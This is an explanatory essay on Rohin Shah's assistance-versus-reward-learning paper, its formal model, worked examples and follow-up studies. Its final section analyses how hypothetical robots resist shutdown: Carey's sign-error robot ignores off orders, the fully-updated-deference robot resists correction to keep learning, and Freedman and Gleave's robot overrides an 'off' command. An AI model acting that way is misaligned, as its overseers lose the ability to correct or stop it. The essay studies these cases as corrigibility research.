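# Rohin Shah's "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning": the argument, the objections and its later use

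## Two designs for an AI system that does not know what people want

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* is a 2020 paper about how an AI system should behave when it does not know exactly what people want from it. Rohin Shah wrote it with nine co-authors, including Rachel Freedman, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. Most of the ten were then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. They presented the paper at the Cooperative AI workshop of NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference, where it won one of four best-paper awards. The paper compares two designs. Under reward learning, one part of the system works out what people want and another part then acts on it. Under assistance, a single decision-maker does both. Shah and his co-authors argue that assistance is the better design.

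Neither design was new, as Shah said in April 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. He credited the models to two earlier lines of work and described the 2020 paper as an attempt to explain why he liked them better than the other things the field could be doing. This account is based on his explanation in that interview and on later papers that restate the formal definitions.

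The older of the two lines of work comes from Oregon State University. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described a helper that watches someone work towards a goal the helper cannot see, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open on a computer, and chooses actions that save the person effort. Fern and colleagues had set out the core of the model in a 2007 conference paper of the same title. The other line began at Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. Researchers now mostly call this an assistance game, though the abbreviation of the original name, CIRL, is still used.

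### Why designers do not simply write the reward down

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the human wants them. Reinforcement learning treats this rule as a complete statement of the best behaviour in every possible circumstance, but no designer has checked them all. Shah described on TalkRL how people have often written a reward function that looked sensible, only for the algorithm to find unexpected behaviour that scored well but was not what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

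The usual fix is to ask people about particular situations. A person can demonstrate the task, say which of two videos shows better behaviour, or step in with a correction, and an algorithm can estimate a reward function from many such judgements. When the evidence consists of observed behaviour, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Some researchers once considered doing this on a very large scale. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes the naive plan, which was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, run IRL on it to recover human values, and train an AI to maximise the result. It presents CIRL as a response to some of the problems people saw in that plan.

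Reward learning in Shah's sense covers both the large version and the small ones. A learning module interacts with the human and estimates the reward function. This estimate can be a probability distribution over many candidate functions. The learning module passes it to a control module, which chooses actions to maximise expected reward under that distribution.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person needs office supplies, and a number θ between 0 and 1 fixes how much she cares about paperclips relative to staples: p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between, and suppose the robot starts out considering all values of θ equally likely.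 If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. In expectation, 90 staples are then worth 75, 50 of each kind are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for their two-phase games that acting on the mean is the best the robot can do once no further evidence can arrive.

Assistance has no such hand-over. The system's only objective is to maximise a true reward function, which it assumes exists and is determined by parameters θ that it does not know. It also assumes that the human, who is part of its environment, knows θ and behaves accordingly. The system learns about θ when, and because, it expects the knowledge to help it maximise the true reward. The objective stays the human's. In another example from the CIRL paper, a robot that notices people wanting coffee in the morning should not end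 up wanting coffee itself.

### The assistance game

Formally, an assistance game has a set of world states S, a set of actions A_H for the human, and a set of actions A_R for the assistant. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) gives the probability of each next state s′. The game also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive, a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. At the start, θ is drawn from the prior, and only the human sees it. Both players then act at every step and see each other's actions.

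Write π_H for the human's policy, meaning her rule for choosing actions, and π_R for the assistant's. Their shared return is

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t, with the state and actions of each step inside R, and the expectation averages over the draw of θ as well as over chance in the world and in the policies. The human's policy may depend on θ. The assistant's cannot, but it may depend on the whole history of play, since something the human did long ago can still be evidence of what she wants.

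This definition has changed little in ten years. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where θ is the blueprint. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) lists nearly the same ingredients, but has the human move first within each step so that the robot can respond at once. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) follows Shah and his co-authors in defining a solution to the game as an assistant policy with the highest expected reward, taking the human's policy as given.

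### From two players to one

The assistant's problem is simpler when the human's policy is fixed. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with showing that the assistant's best response is then the solution of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard kind of decision problem in which a single agent acts while part of the state is hidden from it. The conversion takes three steps.

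1. Add θ to the state, which becomes the pair (s, θ). The assistant sees s and never sees θ, and θ stays constant throughout.

2. Move the human into the transition rule. In state s, a human with parameters θ takes action a_H with probability π_H(a_H | s, θ), and the world then responds to both actions. From the assistant's side, the chance of reaching s′ after its own action a_R is

   P(s′ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R),

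   summed over the human's possible actions. The reward averages over her actions in the same way.

3. Treat what the human does as an observation. The assistant holds a belief b, a probability distribution over θ, and after seeing a_H it updates by Bayes' rule:

   b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ).

The update gives more weight to values of θ that made the observed action likely. The transition rule T drops out because the world's physics does not depend on what the human wants. Fern and colleagues had the same formula, with a goal in place of θ. They also gave a version for an assistant that sees only the resulting state and has to sum over the actions that could have produced it.

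The current state and the belief now hold everything the assistant needs from the past. The value of being in state s with belief b satisfies

V(s, b) = max E[ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · V(s′, b′) ],

where the maximum is over the assistant's action a_R and the expectation draws θ from b. The important symbol is b′, on the right. The assistant's future belief enters the value of its present action, so an action can be worth taking for what it will reveal, or because it will remain useful whichever way the evidence turns out. A control module that has received b from elsewhere, and plans as though b were final, has b in that position.

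What the assistant learns from a person's actions depends heavily on π_H, its model of how a person with given wishes behaves. A common choice is the "noisily rational" human, who picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q measures how well an action serves her over the long run and β how reliably she picks good actions. The model also has to specify whether she acts as she would alone or tries to make her wishes clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a block-building example. A person wants one of two shapes, and in the half-built structure a block on the side fits both, while a block on top fits only the second. Suppose she wants the first shape, the assistant gives that shape a probability of 1/4, and she puts a block on the side. If the assistant assumes that she builds as she would alone, it expects this move with probability 1 if she wants the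 first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second. Its probability for the first shape rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so it still wrongly favors the second. If it assumes instead that she chooses moves to make herself understood, it expects her to put the block on top if she wants the second shape, so it concludes from the block on the side that she wants the first.

Fixing π_H also marks a difference from CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a POMDP reduction too, but in theirs an imaginary coordinator chooses both players' policies, so the optimisation can produce a human who teaches the robot when teaching leads to a better result. In the office-supplies example, suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Working for herself alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make ninety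 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas one of each would lead it to make fifty of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains about 4. In the 2020 reduction, the modeller can put a human who teaches into π_H, but the optimisation will not produce one. Shah's version is closer here to that of Fern and colleagues, who also model the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named this as the key difference between their model and Fern's.

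### Reward learning as a restricted kind of assistance

Shah and his co-authors show that reward learning is a special case of assistance, equivalent to assistance that is "two-phase" and "communicative". Two-phase means that the exchange of information comes before the acting, and that the assistant can no longer ask anything once the acting begins. Turner and colleagues explain that in a communicative game, the human's actions only convey information and do not affect how the world changes.

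The two coincide because each can be rewritten as the other. A reward-learning problem becomes a game with two phases. In the first, the assistant asks questions or just watches, the human answers or gives demonstrations, and the belief changes with each answer or demonstration. In the second, the human contributes nothing more, so the belief stays fixed (b′ = b at every step) and the value equation above reduces to maximising expected reward under a fixed distribution, which is what the control module does. Conversely, splitting a two-phase communicative game at the boundary between its phases gives a learner and a controller.

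A game can also violate each restriction on its own. Turner and colleagues study a communicative game in which the human announces the whole reward function at some random time. The game is not two-phase, because the assistant has to act sensibly before the announcement. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer, who does well to wait somewhere convenient for a range of likely trips.

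An optimal assistant without these restrictions therefore does at least as well in expected reward as a system bound by them, because it can still choose to ask everything first and then act on the answers. It can also do strictly better. In the office-supply game, after the person has made one of each, the robot knows only that θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so it makes fifty of each for an expected reward of 50. If it could ask for the exact value of θ before production started, it would switch to ninety of one kind whenever θ was below 4/9 or above 5/9, and the average reward would rise to about 53.3. An assistant would ask if the question reduced her reward by less than 3.3, but a robot whose learning phase is over cannot ask.

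The proof is easy, and its result is limited. It concerns an average over the prior, so the assistant may well do worse for some particular θ. It also requires a correct prior and a correct π_H. If the model of the human is wrong, more freedom to infer and act is not guaranteed to lead to better results. The proof doesn't establish the size of the assistant's advantage, which is zero in any task where one good conversation at the start would be enough. Finally, it compares optimal agents. Shah acknowledged on TalkRL that the paper doesn't address how to obtain them in practice, which is hard because solving POMDPs takes a great deal of computation.

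Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a form of reward learning. Usually a person demonstrates the whole task, often by steering the robot, and the robot performs it alone in a later episode. Shah noted that many IRL algorithms built on deep neural networks settle on a single reward function, but that the robot can also keep a distribution over reward functions and maximise the expected reward, or act cautiously and maximise something like the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive IRL from their game as the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates expertly without considering what the robot will infer.

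Active reward learning, in which the robot chooses its questions, also belongs to the first design because the robot still finishes asking them before it starts acting.

A natural compromise is to alternate between ten steps of learning and ten of control. Shah and his co-authors call this interactive reward learning. Shah has said it was "mostly just a thing we made up", because people kept suggesting it as a fix and the paper could then show that it does not work. The robot's estimate does improve over time, but the controller still plans as if its current belief will never change, and the learner chooses questions without taking the controller's plans into account. An assistive robot can plan to ask a question later and do useful work in the meantime, such as making a pie crust before it can find out which filling someone wants.

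Shah's distinction depends on whether a system, in choosing an action, considers what it may later learn about the user's goal. The number of separate modules in its software is a poor guide to this. Fern and colleagues use a model that is plainly one of assistance, but their programs alternate between estimating the user's goal and selecting an action. Their simplest rule for selecting actions assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after one step, so, as they point out, it places no value on gathering information. To compensate, they add some look-ahead search over future beliefs.

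### Behaviour and training

Shah also distinguishes what an AI system does from how its developers train it. The 2020 paper is about what the system does. Learning from human feedback, which uses demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, is mainly about training, and Shah thinks it could produce either kind of system. Suppose raters compare recordings of a household robot and consistently prefer the one in which it does the uncontroversial part of a job and checks with the owner before doing the rest. A developer could fit a reward model to those ratings and then, in a separate stage, train a policy against it, and the resulting policy would behave like an assistant. With different ratings, the same two stages could produce a robot that settles on an estimate of what its owner wants and never revisits it.

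Later work has not always distinguished the two. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as a way to train AI assistants and as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of tuning chatbots on people's ratings of their responses. They object, among other things, that RLHF rewards highly rated single replies, which discourages a model from asking a clarifying question whose benefit would only appear a turn later. By Shah's distinction, that is a fault in what the raters judge. Ratings of whole conversations could reward the question, and the trained model would then be the kind of system the 2020 paper recommends, even though nobody had solved an assistance game to produce it.

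## Three behaviours that come from learning and acting in one plan

Shah and his co-authors argue that assistance allows three kinds of behaviour that a reward learner is incapable of. An assistant can make plans that depend on answers it does not have yet, ask only questions that bear on those plans, and learn from what a person is doing while helping her do it. Shah explained each with a household example on TalkRL. The argument is strongest for the first behaviour, because reward learners can already ask relevant questions, and a fairly crude loop of guessing and helping captures most of the benefit of learning from someone at work.

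### Baking before asking

A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistant makes it, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the plan's value. Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie take another hour. Alice gets home in one hour, and the robot has only enough flour for one pie. The right pie is worth 1 to her, minus 0.1 for each hour she waits for it at home, and a wrong pie is worth nothing.

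| Plan | Pie ready after | Alice waits | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, ask, then fill and bake | 2 hours | 1 hour | 0.9 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 3 hours | 2 hours | 0.8 |
| Guess the filling and start now | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 |

A reward learner can either end its learning phase now, which forces the control module to guess, or keep it open until Alice is back. If it waits, the flour sits untouched for an hour, because making a crust is the control module's job. Its best result is therefore 0.8. Separating learning from control lowers the result for Alice by 0.1 because of the idle hour.

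This is the effect of b′ in the value equation. An assistant values the crust at 0.9 because it expects to know which filling to use by the time the crust is ready, while a controller with a fixed belief values the same crust at 0.3.

Alternating between the two modules works only by luck. Suppose the robot interrupts control every thirty minutes to ask whatever it can. The controller starts an apple pie on a guess, since 0.3 is better than nothing, and spends the first hour on the crust. Alice arrives at the one-hour mark, in time for the second break and just before the filling goes in, so the robot gets the full 0.9. If the breaks come every forty minutes instead, Alice is still out at the first one, and by the second the apples have been in the crust for twenty minutes. Thirty-minute breaks also fail if Alice is half an hour late. The controller doesn't expect to learn anything, so it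 fills the crust without waiting for her, whereas an assistant would leave it empty until she arrived.

More frequent breaks don't fix this, because the controller can make its mistake before Alice is home to answer questions. Suppose the robot could also make a crust that suits only apple and saves ten minutes. Under a fixed belief the apple crust is slightly better, at about 0.306 against 0.3, so the controller makes it. Two times in three, Alice then comes home and asks for something else, and there is no flour left.

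The pie is a favourable case for late questions, because nothing the robot does in the first hour depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied tasks where more of the work depends on the missing information. They gave incomplete instructions to agents based on large language models (LLMs) and supplied the missing piece at a fixed point in the task. On a set of short tool-use tasks, they measured how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. When the missing piece was the goal, the success rate was 78% if it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, compared with 40% if it never arrived. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly.

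Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, then

value of the answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

For the pie, C stays at zero until the filling goes in. When an agent has to write a quarterly report and does not know whether the user means fiscal or calendar quarters, C rises with the first table. This pattern does not hold for every task. On software-repair tasks, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%, which contradicts the paper's summary that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On simulated office work, where agents mostly failed anyway, the timing of the goal made no clear difference. An optimal assistant would ask about the quarters at once and about the filling later, because it weighs each question against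 what it could usefully do in the meantime.

### Questions that can wait

Shah's second example is a household robot that has just booted up. It asks its owner when she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint the house, and then where she would like to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer would give it information about θ, her reward parameters, so a module that only estimates θ has no basis for skipping the last two questions. They are pointless because nobody is about to paint the house and Martians are unlikely to come, but only the control module makes predictions of that kind.

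Such a learner may even ask about the Martians first. If dinner is equally likely to be at six or seven, asking the time yields one bit of information, while asking about eight equally likely hiding places yields three. A robot that always picks the question with the highest information gain will therefore start with the hiding places.

The alternative is to compare how much the answer would improve the robot's actions with the burden of asking. Suppose each question puts a burden of 0.01 on the owner, and acting on her true preference is worth 1 while getting it wrong is worth 0. With two possible dinner times, the robot would guess right half the time, so the answer is worth 0.5 and the robot should ask. With two possible paint colours and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the robot will ever paint the house, the answer is worth 0.0005, a twentieth of the burden of asking, so the robot should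 wait. If the owner then comes home with brushes, the chance rises to 1, the answer is worth 0.5, and the robot asks. Waiting until then reduces the expected burden from 0.01 to 0.00001. This works only if the owner will be around to answer when the matter comes up, and in the Martian example she may not be.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into LLM agents. Their method, REVOIR, keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user wants. It simulates the user's answer to a candidate question under those guesses, estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given some example users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences,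 against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The users were also simulated, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would react to the questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, found that a similar rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

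LLM agents without such a rule are poor at telling which questions matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) set 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. A solver works out whether each fact changes the best plan. Many of the facts that change it are paired with one that sounds just as important but doesn't. In a task with two vehicles, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but the second's 10:40 deadline does not. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the paired facts that did not.

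Their tasks also show why importance is a bad guide to what an agent should ask. In one, a factory blends candy, and the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit by $450. The best blend stays the same, so an agent gains nothing by asking about the price. Whether a fact affects the best plan also depends on what the agent already knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides doesn't change the best plan for an agent that has only the records, but it does for one that has learned all the other facts.

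None of this requires the robot to mix asking with acting. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward learner that asks all its questions first and still asks only relevant ones. In its example, a robot can take four steps on a grid to collect food for someone, and it can ask her to rate each of four items. Only two routes could turn out to be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proposed choosing questions by how badly the robot's policy might perform, rather than by uncertainty alone. Even REVOIR, in the cooking tasks, asked all its questions before it committed to a plan.

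The equivalence between reward learning and two-phase communicative assistance leads to the same conclusion. An optimal assistant in such a game chooses questions by how much they will add to the reward in the acting phase, so a learning module can ask relevant questions if it has access to the plans the controller might follow. The learner in Shah's example asks irrelevant questions because it lacks that access.

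The two phases do rule out postponing a question. A robot that must finish asking before it starts work has to ask its owner about the house paint on its first day or settle for a guess. It also cannot make use of corrections. In a question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. With a small model, REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, because a first attempt followed by a correction was often as informative as a question. Every other method they compared needed more clarification.

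### Helping with a task already under way

In Shah's third example, a kitchen robot learns what the human wants by watching her, without asking. It starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is safe whatever else she wants. When she begins to collect the ingredients for a pie, it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. Her actions both help make the pie and show the robot that she is making one, so this is not a communicative game. A reward learner, Shah said, could watch her bake from start to finish and help the next time, but an assistant can help while she is still baking, provided it knows enough about kitchens, and about what people tend to want, to act with some confidence.

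Fern and colleagues had tested something very close to this. In their simulated kitchen, twelve computer-science students prepared dishes from a list of eight recipes, using ingredients from two closed shelves. The assistant saw every action but not the recipe. It could open shelves, fetch, mix and heat, but not pour, since pouring is irreversible. It saved students 54% of their actions under one decision rule and 64% under another, compared with the fewest they would have needed alone. Under the less successful rule, the assistant tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others.

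Both rules picked a step after each of the student's actions without accounting for what the assistant might learn later. When Fern and colleagues added their look-ahead search and ran it on simulated users, the saving in the kitchen rose from 63.8% to at most 64.6%, and computing took about fifteen times as long. In a second game, where the assistant opens doors for someone crossing a grid, the saving rose from 54% to 62%, and computing took about eighty times as long.

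This counts against the claim that reward learning cannot help within a task. Repeatedly estimating and then acting is close to the alternating design with the shortest possible phases, and here it achieved most of what full planning could. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop, in which the assistant repeatedly takes the action with the lowest expected cost under its current belief about the goal. To help with a pie in progress, the robot must keep learning while it works, but it needs a plan that anticipates the learning only if it would benefit from delaying an action or gathering information.

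Training can also produce the behaviour without an explicit estimate of the goal. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) describes pairs of agents trained together in ten-step episodes, on tasks that only one of them, the principal, knows at the start. By the end of training, the assistant earned nearly all of the pair's reward on new tasks that it had to infer from the principal's behaviour. When it could see less of its surroundings, it earned 1.9 of a joint reward of 4.7. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant in Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals.

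### Is the contrast true by definition?

Shah said that the pie plan "cannot be expressed" in the reward-learning paradigm. A sceptic may reply that this follows from how he and his co-authors defined reward learning, which forbids questions once the robot starts acting. In practice, an engineer whose robot didn't know which pie filling to use would add "ask Alice" to the controller's actions.

That reply is correct about the definitions, but adding a new action isn't enough to fix the problem. If the controller still plans as though its belief were final, it will never ask Alice, because asking bothers her slightly and changes nothing. The controller also needs a model of what she might answer and how each answer would change its belief. With both additions, the robot is an assistant, as the paper recommends.

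The definition also fits a real proposal, which is to work out human values first and optimise for them afterwards. Taken literally, this proposal includes the restriction. Many practical systems improvise a mix of learning and acting. For them, "cannot" applies less strictly, and what matters is how much they lose by planning as if they would learn nothing more. In the invented pie example, a reward learner that waits for Alice loses 0.1 and one that guesses loses 0.6. In Fern's kitchen, the loss was under one percentage point.

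The argument also doesn't show that a real assistant would behave well, since it concerns only optimal agents. Approximating an optimal agent brings back some of the faults. For example, REVOIR evaluates each question as if it would act immediately after the answer, so it may assign no value to asking about either of two facts that matter only in combination.

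## Shutdown, and what happens when the assistant's model of people is wrong

One might expect an assistant that keeps learning while it acts to stop when someone tells it to, because the order is strong evidence that its plan is bad. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the people in charge correct it or switch it off. The best-known argument that uncertainty about what people want makes a system corrigible predates the 2020 paper and is based on a very simple game. Critics have mostly challenged the argument by changing the game's assumptions.

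### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one possible action, worth U_a to a human. She knows U_a, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

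A rational human allows the action only if it does her no harm, so waiting is worth E[max(U_a, 0)]. If the robot decides without her, it can get at most max(E[U_a], 0). This is never more than the value of waiting, and it is strictly less whenever the robot thinks U_a could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting is worth 8 because she uses the switch only when the action would hurt her.

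The press has to carry information about U_a. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 4. A reward learner that has finished learning treats the human's press much like the lightning. It could have asked "may I do this?" during its learning phase and earned the same 8. Once that phase is over, it has no reason to keep the switch working.

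The human also has to be good at using the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. In the numerical example, if she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, so the robot should wait as long as she errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, she has to err less than 2% of the time. When the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the general condition for waiting is

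σ² · (average responsiveness) > |μ| · P(correction),

where responsiveness is how fast her probability of allowing the action rises with U_a, and a correction is any choice of hers that overrides the robot's best guess. A designer could make the robot defer more by inflating σ², but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that it then becomes less useful. It does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

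Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a similar result for a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences. If she is rational only within limits, the robot stays under her supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what she wants. They also point out that a person choosing between two options she cannot compare may choose differently on different days without being careless, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality.

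### A mistake in the reward function

The off-switch game assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that ignores shutdown orders because of a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the path is worth either 2 or −50. In one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system values the path at 2 or 54, so it always prefers the path. It can learn something about θ from an order to shut down, but no value of θ would make it stop. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

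If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the path, for an average of 0.9. That protection disappears if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the correct version switch itself off. Compensating it for exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the button reduces its reward. This fails if the robot can gain a little by avoiding the button, for example by reusing its parts.

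Adam Gleave, who has studied the off-switch game, replied that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is true, but an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, so it should depend on as little as possible. Carey would like it to depend on one small, verified module. But his result does not favour reward learning, because a controller with the same misplaced sign takes the same path, and engineers can hard-code a switch into either design.

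Some recent proposals no longer rely on uncertainty alone to give an AI a reason to accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and offers a method meant to work with any goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The person's preferences then depend on what she has just said, so she prefers shutdown if she says "shut down". They concede that a system would find this hard to learn from data about preferences. The priority must also apply before the instruction arrives, or the system could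 avoid the button as Carey's does.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their game is limited because the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also funded Carey's work, developed this into an objection it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder and a co-author of the 2020 paper.

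Suppose an AI has been making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI drops the theory that people want blue paperclips. It now thinks they are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples, and that the wrong product is worth nothing to them. If the right product is worth 1, guessing or making half of each is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose also that, under either theory, people left to themselves would achieve 0.7. Letting the programmer switch it off is then better than guessing or making half of each. But the AI could also resist, find out which theory is right and act on it. This is worth 1 minus whatever value is lost in finding out, so it is the best choice if that loss is below 0.3. In that case, an AI that can foresee this will resist from the start.

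If people want one of the two products, they are better off if the AI resists. The danger is that they want neither, in which case the AI works out which of two wrong theories fits best. In Alexander's version of the joke, the AI asks people their favourite colour, kills them and fills the universe with paperclips of that colour.

Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He also applied the off-switch game to the new option, "keep observing". If that option might be harmful, the AI will propose it and let the human decide, and if it is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. He argued that even if the designers had ruled out the true utility function but kept one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. Russell also defended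 the general strategy of having the AI learn human values. He compared it to writing down a procedure for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number.

Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he said the AI can stop deferring without being certain. It stops once further evidence is not worth the effort of gathering it, and it can predict when that will happen. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on values far from human ones, and the AI would then resist attempts to correct the rule. Alexander concludes that the two men disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

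Two of Russell's replies assume too much. His figure of 99.9% measures the difference between two utility functions by how much people lose, but Carey's faulty function differs from the true one by only a single sign, and the human still loses 50. His off-switch argument works only if the AI can imagine a good reason for the human to press the switch. In the paperclip example, the AI believes that people gain nearly 1 from letting it observe and only 0.7 from shutting it down, so it will interpret the press as a mistake.

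The objection applies to reward learning too, because a strict reward learner finishes updating before it acts. Uncertainty can make an assistant defer for longer, but the designers still need a learning rule that arrives at the right reward function.

### A hundred rounds instead of one

The original game also assumes a single round, a rational human and free feedback. Gleave and Rachel Freedman, another of the 2020 paper's co-authors, relaxed these assumptions one at a time.

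In their first case, the robot plays a hundred rounds and has two actions, a and b, with utilities U_a = −1 and U_b = 1 per round. It does not know these values. In the first round it proposes a, and the human tells it to shut off. It correctly infers that a is not worth doing. In a one-round game it would shut down, since it would have nothing to gain by staying on. But here it has 99 rounds left, and b might be good. If it thinks there is a one-half probability that b is worth 1 per round, and it can ask before trying b, staying on is worth 49.5 on average and shutting down is worth 0. So the optimal robot ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes b in the next. The human approves, and she gets a total utility of 99 over the remaining rounds.

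She is better off in this case, but the problem arises partly because "off" was her only way to reject a. Freedman and Gleave fix the game by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human who knows that b is good will say "wait". If she says "off" instead, the robot can conclude that nothing it could do would help her, so it has no reason to stay on.

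The repair can fail if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly says "off" 10% of the time when the robot could be useful, and always says it when the robot could only do harm. If the robot starts out 95% sure that it can be useful, then after hearing "off" it is still about 66% sure (0.095/(0.095 + 0.05)). If being useful is worth 1 per round and doing harm is worth -1, the best robot ignores the order and carries on. It would obey only if it had started out less than about 91% sure.

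Freedman and Gleave expect such mistakes to become more common as the assistant's plans get longer, because a plan with many branches is hard to judge. The human could insist on plans that ask her before every small step, but the number of questions would grow with the number of rounds. An optimal assistant weighs each question against the burden of answering it, so it will take a step it is nearly sure about without asking, and she gets no chance to stop it first. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results of the original off-switch game hold only if giving feedback is no burden.

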